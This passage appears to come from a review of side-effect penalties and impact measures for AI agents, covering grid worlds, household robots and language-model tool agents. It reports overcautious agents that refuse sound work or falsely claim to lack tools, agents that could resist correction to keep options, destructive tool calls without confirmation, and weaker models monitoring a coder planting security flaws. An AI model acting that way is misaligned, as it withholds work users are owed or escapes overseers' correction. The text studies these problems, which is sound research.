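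The measure also concerns what the agent can do, which can differ from what people can do. If a sofa blocks a fire exit, a flat robot that can drive under the sofa can still use the exit, but people can't. The paper neither assumes nor models other agents, and contrasts this with empathic deep Q-learning, which tries to preserve what another agent could achieve. This approach is closer to what people want, but the designer has to know or guess the other person's goals. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, add that the agent's abilities can conflict with people's. An agent that tries to stay able to do many things may stop people from correcting it, or go so far away that they can't easily reach it.

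The choice of goals matters most for overcaution. Changing the goals can change the penalty even when the room and the formula stay the same. If the designer replaces the flower goal with a goal of standing by the window, breaking the vase no longer changes any entry in the table, and no value of λ protects the vase. If the designer adds a goal of keeping the sofa in its exact position, pushing the sofa becomes a noticeable loss.

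Turner replies that goals have a lot in common, so even random ones are informative. The evidence partly supports this, since five random goals were enough to protect the crate and one was enough to reduce damage in SafeLife. The 2022 paper tested the claim more directly by letting an AUP agent and an ordinary agent act for ten steps, then revealing one of 1,000 new random goals and scoring how well each agent did overall. In the crate world, the AUP agent did better on 780 of the goals. In the world with the pacing person, it did better on only 493, though its average was slightly higher because its wins were larger than its losses. Protecting some random goals therefore helps with others, but how much depends on the world.

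The paper also derives a penalty from the assumption that the designer will reveal the true goal later. If this happens with probability p at each step, the best behaviour until then is to maximize the expected reward minus p/(1 − p) times the average attainable utility lost compared with doing nothing. If the designer expects to correct the agent after about 100 steps, p is 0.01 and the weight λ is about 0.0101. The other methods give λ no such meaning. However, the designer still has to specify which goals are possible, because the average is taken over them. Gains on some goals also cancel losses on others in this formula, so it doesn't justify penalizing absolute differences or counting only losses. Turner and colleagues say that choosing between those two is still more of an art than a science.

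A designer could also use goals from the agent's earlier jobs. Turner and colleagues imagine an agent that first learns to handle vases, then to clean, then to make goods with expensive equipment. On its next job, it would already have value estimates that change when it breaks a vase, makes a mess or damages a machine. This seems more promising than using random goals, because somebody has already judged those jobs worth doing.

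### Adjusting λ during use

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of the penalty but drop the value estimates. Any score will do, such as a smaller language model's rating of how suspicious an action looks. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between the scores for an action and the scores for a cautious default. After each action, the method updates the weight:

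λ(next) = λ + η · (harm − α)

Here harm is between 0 and 1, α is the rate of harm the designer will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With η = 0.3 and α = 0.05, an action with harm 1 raises λ by 0.285, and an action with harm 0 lowers it by 0.015. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm is at most α if the default action is harmless and every other action gets a positive penalty.

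They tested the method on 300 software repairs, where a coding agent produced three patches of differing thoroughness. In about half the cases, the most thorough patch contained a deliberate security flaw. Ten weaker models scored the patches, and the least thorough patch was the default.

| Method | Flawed patches used | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target α = 0.05 | 5.0% | 14.3% |
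| Target α = 0.25 | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method met its targets closely, but with a 5% target it kept only about a seventh of the gain over always using the default. Some of this loss was unavoidable because many of the best patches were flawed. A simpler version of the test shows the overcaution more clearly. Only 30% of its best patches were flawed and two sound alternatives were always available, but with a 5% target the system used none of the patches in 66% of cases. The loss was smaller in text-based adventure games. With a 10% target in *Pendragon Rising*, violations fell from 30% to 8% and the agent kept 76% of its reward.

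Overman and Bayati also compared their method, which changes λ, with a fixed λ in a grid world where the animals the agent had to avoid were common in summer and rare in winter. In one winter run, the agent with the fixed λ waited for up to 33 steps in a row and visited 19 squares, while the agent with the changing λ waited for at most 12 and visited 36, though it also did more harm. When the two methods had about the same rate of harm over many runs, the agent with the changing λ earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for the fixed λ.

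Adjusting λ can't correct a distance that ranks changes wrongly. If distance is measured in pixels, the delivery robot either breaks the vase or does nothing, depending on λ. A controller with α = 0.05 would lower λ until the robot broke a vase, raise it until the robot did nothing, and then start again. The robot would break a vase on 5% of its assigned deliveries and do nothing on the rest, which would satisfy the guarantee. The method also needs someone to observe each harm after it happens, and Overman and Bayati say it is less suited to very rare catastrophes.

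### The seven cases by attainable utility

The table uses absolute changes and two sets of goals. The first set is the three goals from the worked example, except that the flower goal now gives reward for every vase that holds flowers. The second set adds three household goals: cooking eggs tomorrow, leaving by the fire exit, and giving a patient the prescribed dose. The omelette uses the last eggs, which are 10 steps away. The exit is 20 steps away, and the robot needs 20 more steps to clear it if the sofa blocks it. The figures for a hundred vases do not include the time it takes to fill them.

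| Change | Three goals | Six goals |
|---|---|---|
| Curtains opened | 0 | 0 |
| Sofa moved a metre | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| Eggs broken for an ordered omelette | 0 | 0.15 |
| One vase broken | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| A hundred vases broken | 30 | 15 |
| Sofa moved a metre, blocking the fire exit | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| One digit changed on a medicine label | 0 | 0 |

With three goals, the penalty matches what people would want in the first five cases. It grows with repeated damage because the flower goal gives a reward for each vase. If the reward were only for having flowers in some vase, the robot could break all but one with almost no penalty.

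The household goals improve the result for the blocked exit but worsen the result for the eggs. The blocked exit now counts six times as much as an ordinary push, but still only a fifth as much as the vase, because the robot can clear the exit in 20 steps, even though a person in a smoke-filled room may not be able to. The eggs now count as much as the vase, because cooking the omelette today rules out cooking eggs tomorrow.

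The change to the label still adds no penalty, even if one of the goals is to give the correct dose. The robot remembers the prescription, so it could still give the patient 10 milligrams, whatever the label says. The patient, who has only the label to go by, takes 70. With a goal that rewards the patient's health, the penalty would include the death if the agent simulated the future, but with equal weights the death would add about as much as a broken vase. To make the death the largest penalty, the designer has to give that goal a far larger weight, and has to know beforehand that it deserves one.

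## Learning from people which changes matter

None of the distances so far ranks a changed medicine label highest unless the designer already knows that it should. Some researchers think a distance needs information about human values to work, while others think a rough distance without it can still prevent the worst outcomes.

### The dispute over value-free distances

Lindner and colleagues take the first position. Their argument has four steps:

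1. A side-effect penalty stands in for the part of the reward that the designer left out, which covers everything in the environment besides the task.
2. That missing part depends on how large a change is and on whether people would find it bad, neutral or good.
3. A distance that measures only size gives two equally large changes the same penalty, even if people dread one and welcome the other.
4. Tuning λ can't correct this, because λ multiplies both penalties by the same number.

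Their example is the chemical plant whose penalty measures waste by mass. The seven cases also support the third step, since pixel counts, the box-overlap score and both reachability distances gave the sofa the same value whether or not it blocked the fire exit. The first step is easier to dispute, because a designer may want the penalty only to guard against disasters, and then it doesn't have to cover everything the reward omits.

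Armstrong's bucket of water example, described earlier, supports the same conclusion. Spilling the water is equally irreversible whether or not anyone cares about it, so a distance measure that doesn't depend on people's wishes must be wrong in one of the two cases. Making the measure depend on those wishes would already require learning people's values.

In her AXRP interview, Krakovna accepts that a useful measure needs such information, but she also makes a case for a rough one. She describes work on side effects as "minimalistic value alignment". Her reasoning is that human values are complicated, and a heuristic such as low impact might be easier to capture. An agent that followed it might not do exactly what people want, but it might at least not turn the Earth into paperclips.

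Krakovna and Stuart Armstrong took the two positions in a forum discussion of a post she wrote under the name Vika. The post, *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), describes a car whose agent has no incentive to brake for a pedestrian once the car is moving. Armstrong commented that the example shows a need for "semantic structure", meaning information about what things are and which changes to them matter. For instance, a pedestrian dying is bad, but a pigeon flying off the road is fine. Krakovna replied that the example was about the baseline. In her view, distances based on options already distinguish the two cases, because hitting the pedestrian removes more options than startling the pigeon does.

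Koen Holtman, another commenter, then asked about an agent that has to drive over one human, some number of pigeons, or some number of cats. People have very particular views about this choice, and he doubted that tuning constants in a formula for lost options could reproduce them.

Turner answered that a penalty can serve two purposes: stopping a very capable agent from gaining catastrophic power, and preventing ordinary damage such as broken vases. He thinks the second is hopeless without the first, at least for a superhuman agent. If the first is solvable at all, he thinks it won't need semantic structure, because the agent only has to avoid gaining much power for itself. He also thinks a designer can prevent much of the ordinary damage without semantic structure, and cites the SafeLife results. But he grants that preventing all of it would require semantic structure, because the choice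 between cats and pigeons depends on values, and a vase on the other side of the planet has no effect on what the agent can achieve.

Holtman disagreed about power, because he expects catastrophes mainly when two or more power-seeking parties with different goals share an environment. He therefore wants models that represent at least two players. He also pointed out that a penalty for departing from the present world already contains a lot of semantic structure if that world is the real one.

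Krakovna ended up close to Turner's view. She would like to use as little semantic structure as possible but thinks designers are unlikely to manage with none. So nobody in the exchange claimed that a value-free distance could rank all seven cases, and the remaining disagreement is about whether a rough measure can prevent disasters. There is little evidence on that. No agent on the SafeLife boards could gain power over anyone, and the closest test is the small grid world in which the attainable-utility agent left its off switch alone. In a house, the worst outcome may be a patient's death, which an agent could cause without gaining any power. Even if a rough measure did prevent every disaster, the agent might still be too cautious to move a sofa.

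In talk slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Krakovna listed as an open question whether it is useful to measure side effects at all if an agent can learn to avoid them with people in the loop.

### What an intact vase reveals

One source of information is already in the room. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, observe that people have usually been acting in a place before a robot arrives. If a fragile vase is still whole in the middle of the floor, those people were probably taking care of it. The researchers' algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), turns this idea into a calculation about a previous occupant called Alice:

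1. The designer lists features of the room, such as the number of broken vases. Alice's reward is a weighted sum of these features, and the robot doesn't know the weights θ.
2. The robot observes the room once, in state s₀, and assumes that Alice has been acting there for the last T steps.
3. It assumes that she chooses almost at random between actions that are about equally good for her, and nearly always takes the best action when it is much better than the rest.
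4. For each candidate θ, it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that end in s₀. The sum is p(s₀ | θ).
5. It searches for the θ that best explains s₀, given a prior over the weights.
6. It then acts on the sum θ(Alice) + λ · θ(task), where θ(task) is the reward that the designer wrote. Here λ multiplies the task reward, so a larger λ makes the robot less cautious.

Suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times. If she didn't care about the vase, she would break it with probability 0.5 on each crossing, and it would survive all ten with probability 0.001. If she did care, she would break it with probability 0.01 on each crossing, and it would survive all ten with probability 0.90. An intact vase is therefore about 930 times as likely if she cares.

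The robot learns much less from the sofa. Alice might knock it out of place on 1% of crossings if she doesn't care where it stands, and on 0.1% if she does. After ten crossings, the sofa is still in place with probability 0.90 if she doesn't care and 0.99 if she does, so finding it in place is almost no evidence of her wishes. The robot can therefore learn to protect the vase while treating the sofa as free to move, even though the sofa covers far more pixels.

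However, the evidence about the sofa builds up. After 1,000 crossings, an undisturbed sofa is about 8,500 times as likely if Alice cares where it is as if she doesn't. If the sofa is too heavy for anyone to knock out of place, and the robot has overestimated that risk, it will wrongly conclude that she wants the sofa exactly where it is and will be overcautious.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) interprets the same evidence in another way, treating the state of the room as a choice the person made from all the states in which the robot might have found it. Each possible state represents the histories that could have led to it.

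### The tests, including a penalty for deviation

Shah and colleagues compared four agents in small grid worlds where the designer's reward usually left something out. The first agent followed that reward alone. The second also received a penalty for any deviation of the listed features from their values in s₀, a feature distance with the starting-state baseline. The third had a relative reachability penalty with the inaction baseline, and the fourth used RLSP. They tuned λ for every method that had one.

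| World | Reward alone | Deviation penalty | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Toy train | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Apples | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Batteries, easy | Pass | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Pass |
| Batteries, hard | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |

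The toy train runs around a track by itself and breaks if the agent steps on it. The agent with the deviation penalty broke it immediately, because a broken train's position stops changing. RLSP gave no weight to the train's position, because no preference about it helped to explain s₀.

In the battery world, the train stops unless someone gives it a new battery within 10 steps. Alice started with two batteries, and one is left when the robot arrives. The easy version rewards the robot for keeping the train running and for standing at a door, while the hard version rewards it only for standing at the door. Both penalties treat using a battery as a side effect, so in the hard version both agents let the train stop. RLSP inferred from the missing battery that Alice wanted the train to run. It also inferred that she disliked batteries, because the two explanations fit the evidence almost equally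 well.

The apple world had no task reward. The robot found two apples in a basket, inferred that Alice wanted apples there, and picked more. The researchers aren't sure this is desirable, because a robot might carry out a task it inferred instead of the one Alice set.

RLSP failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. She would have left it whole whether or not she cared about it, so RLSP inferred a weight close to zero for keeping it intact, and the robot broke it. When the researchers withheld her starting point, the inference also covered histories in which the vase was in her way, and the robot did not break it.

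The deviation penalty and relative reachability use different baselines, but both failed the battery test, so that failure comes from treating a welcome change as damage. However, the test worlds were tiny, the robot knew exactly how they worked, and its features already included the number of broken vases. The tests show that RLSP can weight a good list of features, but not whether it could find one.

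RLSP also depends on T, how long Alice has been acting. If the robot underestimates T, it learns little about her wishes. If it overestimates T, it still learns what to avoid but may miss what she wants, because picking only two apples in 100 steps would imply that she didn't want them much. The inferred reward also encourages inaction. It is usually highest for the room as Alice left it, so it conflicts with almost any task. Shah and colleagues suggest separating her tasks from her background conditions, such as keeping vases whole, but they don't have a way to do it.

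### Asking which features may change

A robot can also ask people which changes matter. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, divide the features of a room into three groups. The robot may change the *free* features, must never change the *locked* ones, and doesn't yet know whether it may change the *unknown* ones. It treats the unknown features as locked until someone answers. The robot is therefore overcautious by design, and it asks questions to become less so.

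Asking the user about every feature would be tedious, so the robot first discards irrelevant questions. Suppose it has to reach a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet, and others require it to move a box or open a door. The robot works out its best route for each of various combinations of answers and notes what each route would change. It never asks about a box or door that none of these routes would affect.

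The robot then chooses one query about at most k of the remaining features. For each possible query, it considers every possible set of true answers and finds the largest amount by which another query of the same size would have done better. This amount is the query's *maximum regret*, and the robot asks the query with the smallest one.

Suppose the delivery robot has a slow, safe route with a reward of 2. It could get a reward of 9 if it is allowed to move the sofa, or 7 if it is allowed to dirty the rug, but it can ask about only one of these changes.

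| Question | Worst case | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| May I move the sofa? | Only the rug is free, so the other question would have earned 7 instead of 2 | 5 |
| May I dirty the rug? | Only the sofa is free, so the other question would have earned 9 instead of 2 | 7 |

The robot asks about the sofa. It can choose this question without the probability of each answer, which is useful when it has no data about the user, but an improbable answer can determine which question it asks.

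The calculation can be slow, because in the worst case the robot has to plan once for every subset of the relevant features, which means 1,024 times for ten features. Zhang and colleagues reduce the amount of planning by skipping subsets whose best route they already know, which removes 11 of the 16 subsets in the example with the switch. They also prove that the robot can ignore some queries without missing the best one.

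They tested the rule in 1,500 trials on a six-by-six grid with ten carpets in random places. It found a query with the smallest maximum regret every time, and it scaled much better than an exhaustive search. Its advantage over simpler rules was greatest when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant. When the robot could ask about nearly all the relevant carpets, picking them at random worked about as well. The simulated user always answered correctly, so the trials don't show how people would cope with the questions.

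The 2018 method starts from a route that is already safe. The same group's later paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, covers a robot that has no such route. Its method aims to minimize the expected number of questions the robot must ask to find one or prove that none exists. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects (2022)* describes an agent that pushes a box over a rug without knowing that anyone objects. The paper combines learning from user feedback with "environment shaping", or changing the surroundings to make the damage less likely.

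Lindner and colleagues suggest that the agent could treat a large distance as a sign that the designer should give feedback, instead of subtracting it from the reward.

### The seven cases, inferred and asked

The table assumes a typical home and a user who answers exactly what the robot asks.

| Change | Inferred from the room | Answer to "May I change this?" |
|---|---|---|
| Curtains opened | Harmless, if they are sometimes open and sometimes closed | Yes |
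| Sofa moved a metre | Probably harmless, unless it has stood still for years | Yes |
| Eggs broken for an ordered omelette | Harmless, if there are eggshells in the bin | Yes |
| One vase broken | Harmful | No |
| A hundred vases broken | A hundred times as harmful as one | No |
| Sofa moved a metre, blocking the fire exit | Harmful only if a clear exit is one of the features | Yes, if the question mentions only the sofa |
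| One digit changed on a medicine label | Almost no evidence | No |

An unaltered medicine label is weak evidence that people care about the digits on it, because people rarely alter those digits even when they have no interest in them. RLSP failed on the distant vase for the same reason. The robot can find out by asking, provided that it identifies the label as something to ask about.

In the fire exit example, the problem is that the question asks the user for permission to move the sofa without saying where it will go. Zhang and colleagues note that a permission could depend on other features. For example, a box may move only a short distance, or an inner door may stay open only while the outer one is closed. Conditions like these would handle the fire exit case, but they greatly increase the number of possible questions.

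### Weights from human judgements

Both general formulas for a distance, the sum over features and the sum over sources of value, can include weights. On AXRP, Krakovna says human preferences could enter in two places, these weights and the description of the state. In the forum discussion, Vika suggests that an agent might learn some of these preferences without explicit instruction, by observing how people have arranged the world.

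A designer could also fit the weights to people's judgements. The designer should ask people which of two changes to a room they would mind more, rather than which changed room looks more like the original. Most people would say that a moved sofa makes a room look more different than a new digit on a label does, so a distance fitted to answers about appearance would have the same faults as a pixel count.

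Suppose the designer shows people two changes, A and B, and models the share who consider A worse as

1 / (1 + e^(d(B) − d(A))).

If 90% of people consider the broken vase worse than the moved sofa, the vase's distance is larger than the sofa's by about 2.2. An even split means the two distances are equal. To fix the zero point, the designer can include pairs in which one of the rooms hasn't changed.

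The method estimates large gaps poorly. If everyone agrees that a hundred broken vases are worse than one, the formula fits a gap of 10 or 1,000 about equally well, so we learn only that the gap is large. This matters because the range of usable penalty weights depends on the size of the gaps. Asking people for exchange rates would help, such as how many broken vases would be as bad as a blocked fire exit, though some people will refuse to name a number of vases for a changed medicine label.

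Comparing every pair of the seven cases takes only 21 comparisons, but for 1,000 changes it would take almost 500,000. A designer would therefore describe every change with the same list of features and fit a weight to each feature, or train a network to predict people's answers. With either method, a change that the features or the network can't detect will still count as no change.

### Harm through what someone believes

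A blind woman who lives alone walks quickly through her living room because she knows where everything is. While she is out, a robot pushes the sofa a metre into her usual path. The sofa is undamaged, and the robot could put it back in 20 steps. She comes home, walks as she always does, and falls over it.

The same push in a sighted person's home would do no harm, since the owner would see the sofa and walk round it. The blind woman would also be safe if the robot had told her, even though the sofa would be in the same place. The push is dangerous because she has a false belief about the room. In *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2022) call unintended changes to what agents know or believe *epistemic side effects*. They describe a way to avoid harmful ones in reinforcement learning, but only in some cases.

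A distance that compared the woman's beliefs before and after the push would miss the problem, because she still thinks the sofa is by the wall. Her belief was true before the push and is now false. The distance would have to compare what she believes with what is true, and count the new errors.

Such a distance would also register the change to the medicine label, because the patient who reads it comes to believe that the dose is 70 milligrams when the doctor prescribed 10. None of the earlier distances registered this change when it happened.

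But a robot penalized for every false belief it caused would be overcautious in a new way. If it put a cup in the dishwasher while the owner was out, the owner would briefly be wrong about where the cup was. The robot could avoid the penalty by leaving the cup alone, or by announcing everything it did. So false beliefs need weights too, which depend on the person and what they are about to do.

The blind woman's home also shows how inference and questions can complement each other. If her furniture hasn't moved for years, RLSP would correctly infer that she cares where it stands. But it might wrongly infer the same about a sighted neighbour whose sofa has stayed put only because it is heavy. Asking each of them whether they care where the furniture stands would distinguish the two cases.

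### Agents that work on files and records

For an agent that runs on a language model, the state often consists of files, messages and database records. Simple distances fail here, as they do in a physical room. Reformatting a long document may change 10,000 characters without harming anyone, while changing one digit of a bank account number can send a payment to a stranger.

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, attach the missing information to the agent's tools, which are the functions it can call. Their simulated office, EffectWorld, gives each tool one of four types:

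| Type | Meaning | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes an answer without touching the state | Don't call it if the answer is already known |
| Read | Looks at the state without changing it | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | Makes a change that someone can correct later | Read the present state first |
| Destructive | Makes a change that no one can take back | Propose it and wait for confirmation |

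The types depend on consequences, so sending an email counts as destructive because the recipients will have read it, even though the mailbox only gains one message. Each tool also declares which records it reads and writes, and whether calling it twice has the same result as calling it once. A program can then replay the agent's actions and check them against the rules, without a human or another model as judge. A task also counts as failed if any record outside its goal has changed.

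These types share a weakness with reachability, because they classify actions by whether they can be undone, regardless of how much they matter. A tool that edits the dose in a patient's record would count as a write and need no confirmation, since someone can correct the dose later. An email with birthday wishes would need confirmation because it can't be unsent. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a census of 98,291 registered tools, which found that such labels are common but too coarse to show what a call does.

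They measured both damage and needless caution, mainly in Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters. Before any extra training, it made 94 destructive calls without confirmation in 498 office tasks and changed unrelated records in 10% of the tasks. It was also sometimes too cautious. When users asked it to cancel an event and said it didn't need to check with them, it succeeded only 32% of the time.

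After training on example conversations, the model completed 99% of the office tasks with no violations. On a harder set, its success in the cancellation tasks rose to 96%. Better training reduced both the damage and the needless questions, which changing λ alone can't do when the distance measure ranks changes wrongly.

The results were worse with unfamiliar tools. Kovalenko and Redchych tested the models in an online shop they had not been trained on, and on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark. The last three rows each give results with one part of the filtered training data changed.

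| Training | Shop tasks completed | Destructive shop calls without confirmation | Correct calls on the benchmark | Unsuitable requests declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 7 | 88.0% | 88.8% |
| All data | 79.0% | 37 | 31.4% | 95.8% |
| Standard refusals filtered out | 82.6% | 24 | 84.8% | 75.0% |
| Tasks added where the right tool is missing | 77.9% | 42 | 87.0% | 75.0% |
| Effects written into the tool descriptions | 83.9% | 19 | 85.5% | 75.0% |
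| Requests added that no offered tool quite fits | 73.9% | 64 | 86.7% | 89.6% |

The second row shows severe overcaution. Some of the public training conversations contained standard refusals, and the model learned to give them in the wrong places. Although its results in the simulated office still looked perfect, it made no tool call in 374 of 400 simple requests that each needed one. In 255 of these, it said it had no access to a tool it had just received.

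The last row shows that a correction in one place can cause harm in another. The model learned to decline unsuitable requests as well as the original did, but it made 64 shop calls that paid, cancelled or refunded without confirmation. Kovalenko and Redchych think that a sharper choice between calling and declining displaced the step of asking for confirmation. Writing the effects into the tool descriptions helped only a little, if at all, since the fall from 24 to 19 is too small to rule out chance.

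A count of violations can also reward an agent for doing nothing. When the researchers added the missing-tool tasks to the training of a smaller model, Falcon3-3B, its calls per shop task fell from 6.20 to 0.01. Like the robot that leaves the box undelivered, the model did almost nothing. It committed no violations, but its success rate fell from 35% to 17%.

No version of Qwen3-4B learned to ask which of two contacts with the same name the user meant. In one set of 45 meeting requests, the trained model invited the wrong person 22 times. The simulated user also confirmed almost any proposal, including some about the wrong record, so the tests may overstate how much protection confirmation gives. Most of the results come from a single training run, and all the models are small.

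Other benchmarks mostly measure one side of the problem. Kovalenko and Redchych report that *ClawsBench* (2026) found unsafe actions in 7% to 33% of runs by office agents, even with full supporting software. *When2Call* (2025) tests whether a model chooses correctly between calling a tool, asking a question and declining. An agent could do well on *ClawsBench* by doing very little, so a designer who wants to detect overcaution has to measure both unsafe actions and failures to act.

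### Language models as judges

A designer could also have a language model rate how bad a change is and use the rating as the distance. The model's training text covers medicine doses, fire exits and omelettes, so it might rank the seven cases well from a written description, without a list of features for each. *R-Judge* (2024), another benchmark in the review by Kovalenko and Redchych, tests the related skill of recognising a risky course of action in a record of what an agent did.

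The judge may be wrong because it sees only what the description includes. If a change is described only as "updated the label", the judge can't detect that 10 became 70. Models also react to surface features. Kovalenko and Redchych mention earlier work in which chat models refused safe requests because they resembled unsafe ones, and their own model, when asked for an external rate of return, called a tool that calculates the internal one. A judge with the same weakness would mistake harmless changes for dangerous ones and dangerous changes for harmless ones.

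The software-repair experiment by Overman and Bayati, described earlier, used scores from weaker models in this way, and the system often rejected every patch even when some were sound. This suggests that the models' scores placed many sound patches far from the default.

A judge's scores may also violate the triangle inequality. An agent could delete a folder one file at a time, and the judge might score each deletion as trivial even if it would score deleting the whole folder as serious. To catch this, the designer would have to show the judge the total change from the baseline as well as the latest step.

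A judge may be more useful for deciding when the agent should ask the user first, a use Lindner and colleagues suggest for penalties in general. Suppose the agent loses 1 point each time it interrupts the user. If a change has a 2% chance of causing a loss of 1,000 points, the expected loss is 20, and the agent should ask. If moving the sofa has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 5, the expected loss is 0.05, and the agent should move it without asking. The agent needs reasonable estimates of both the chance and the loss. If the judge rates every moved sofa as a possible disaster, the agent will ask every time, and the user will soon start approving requests without reading them.
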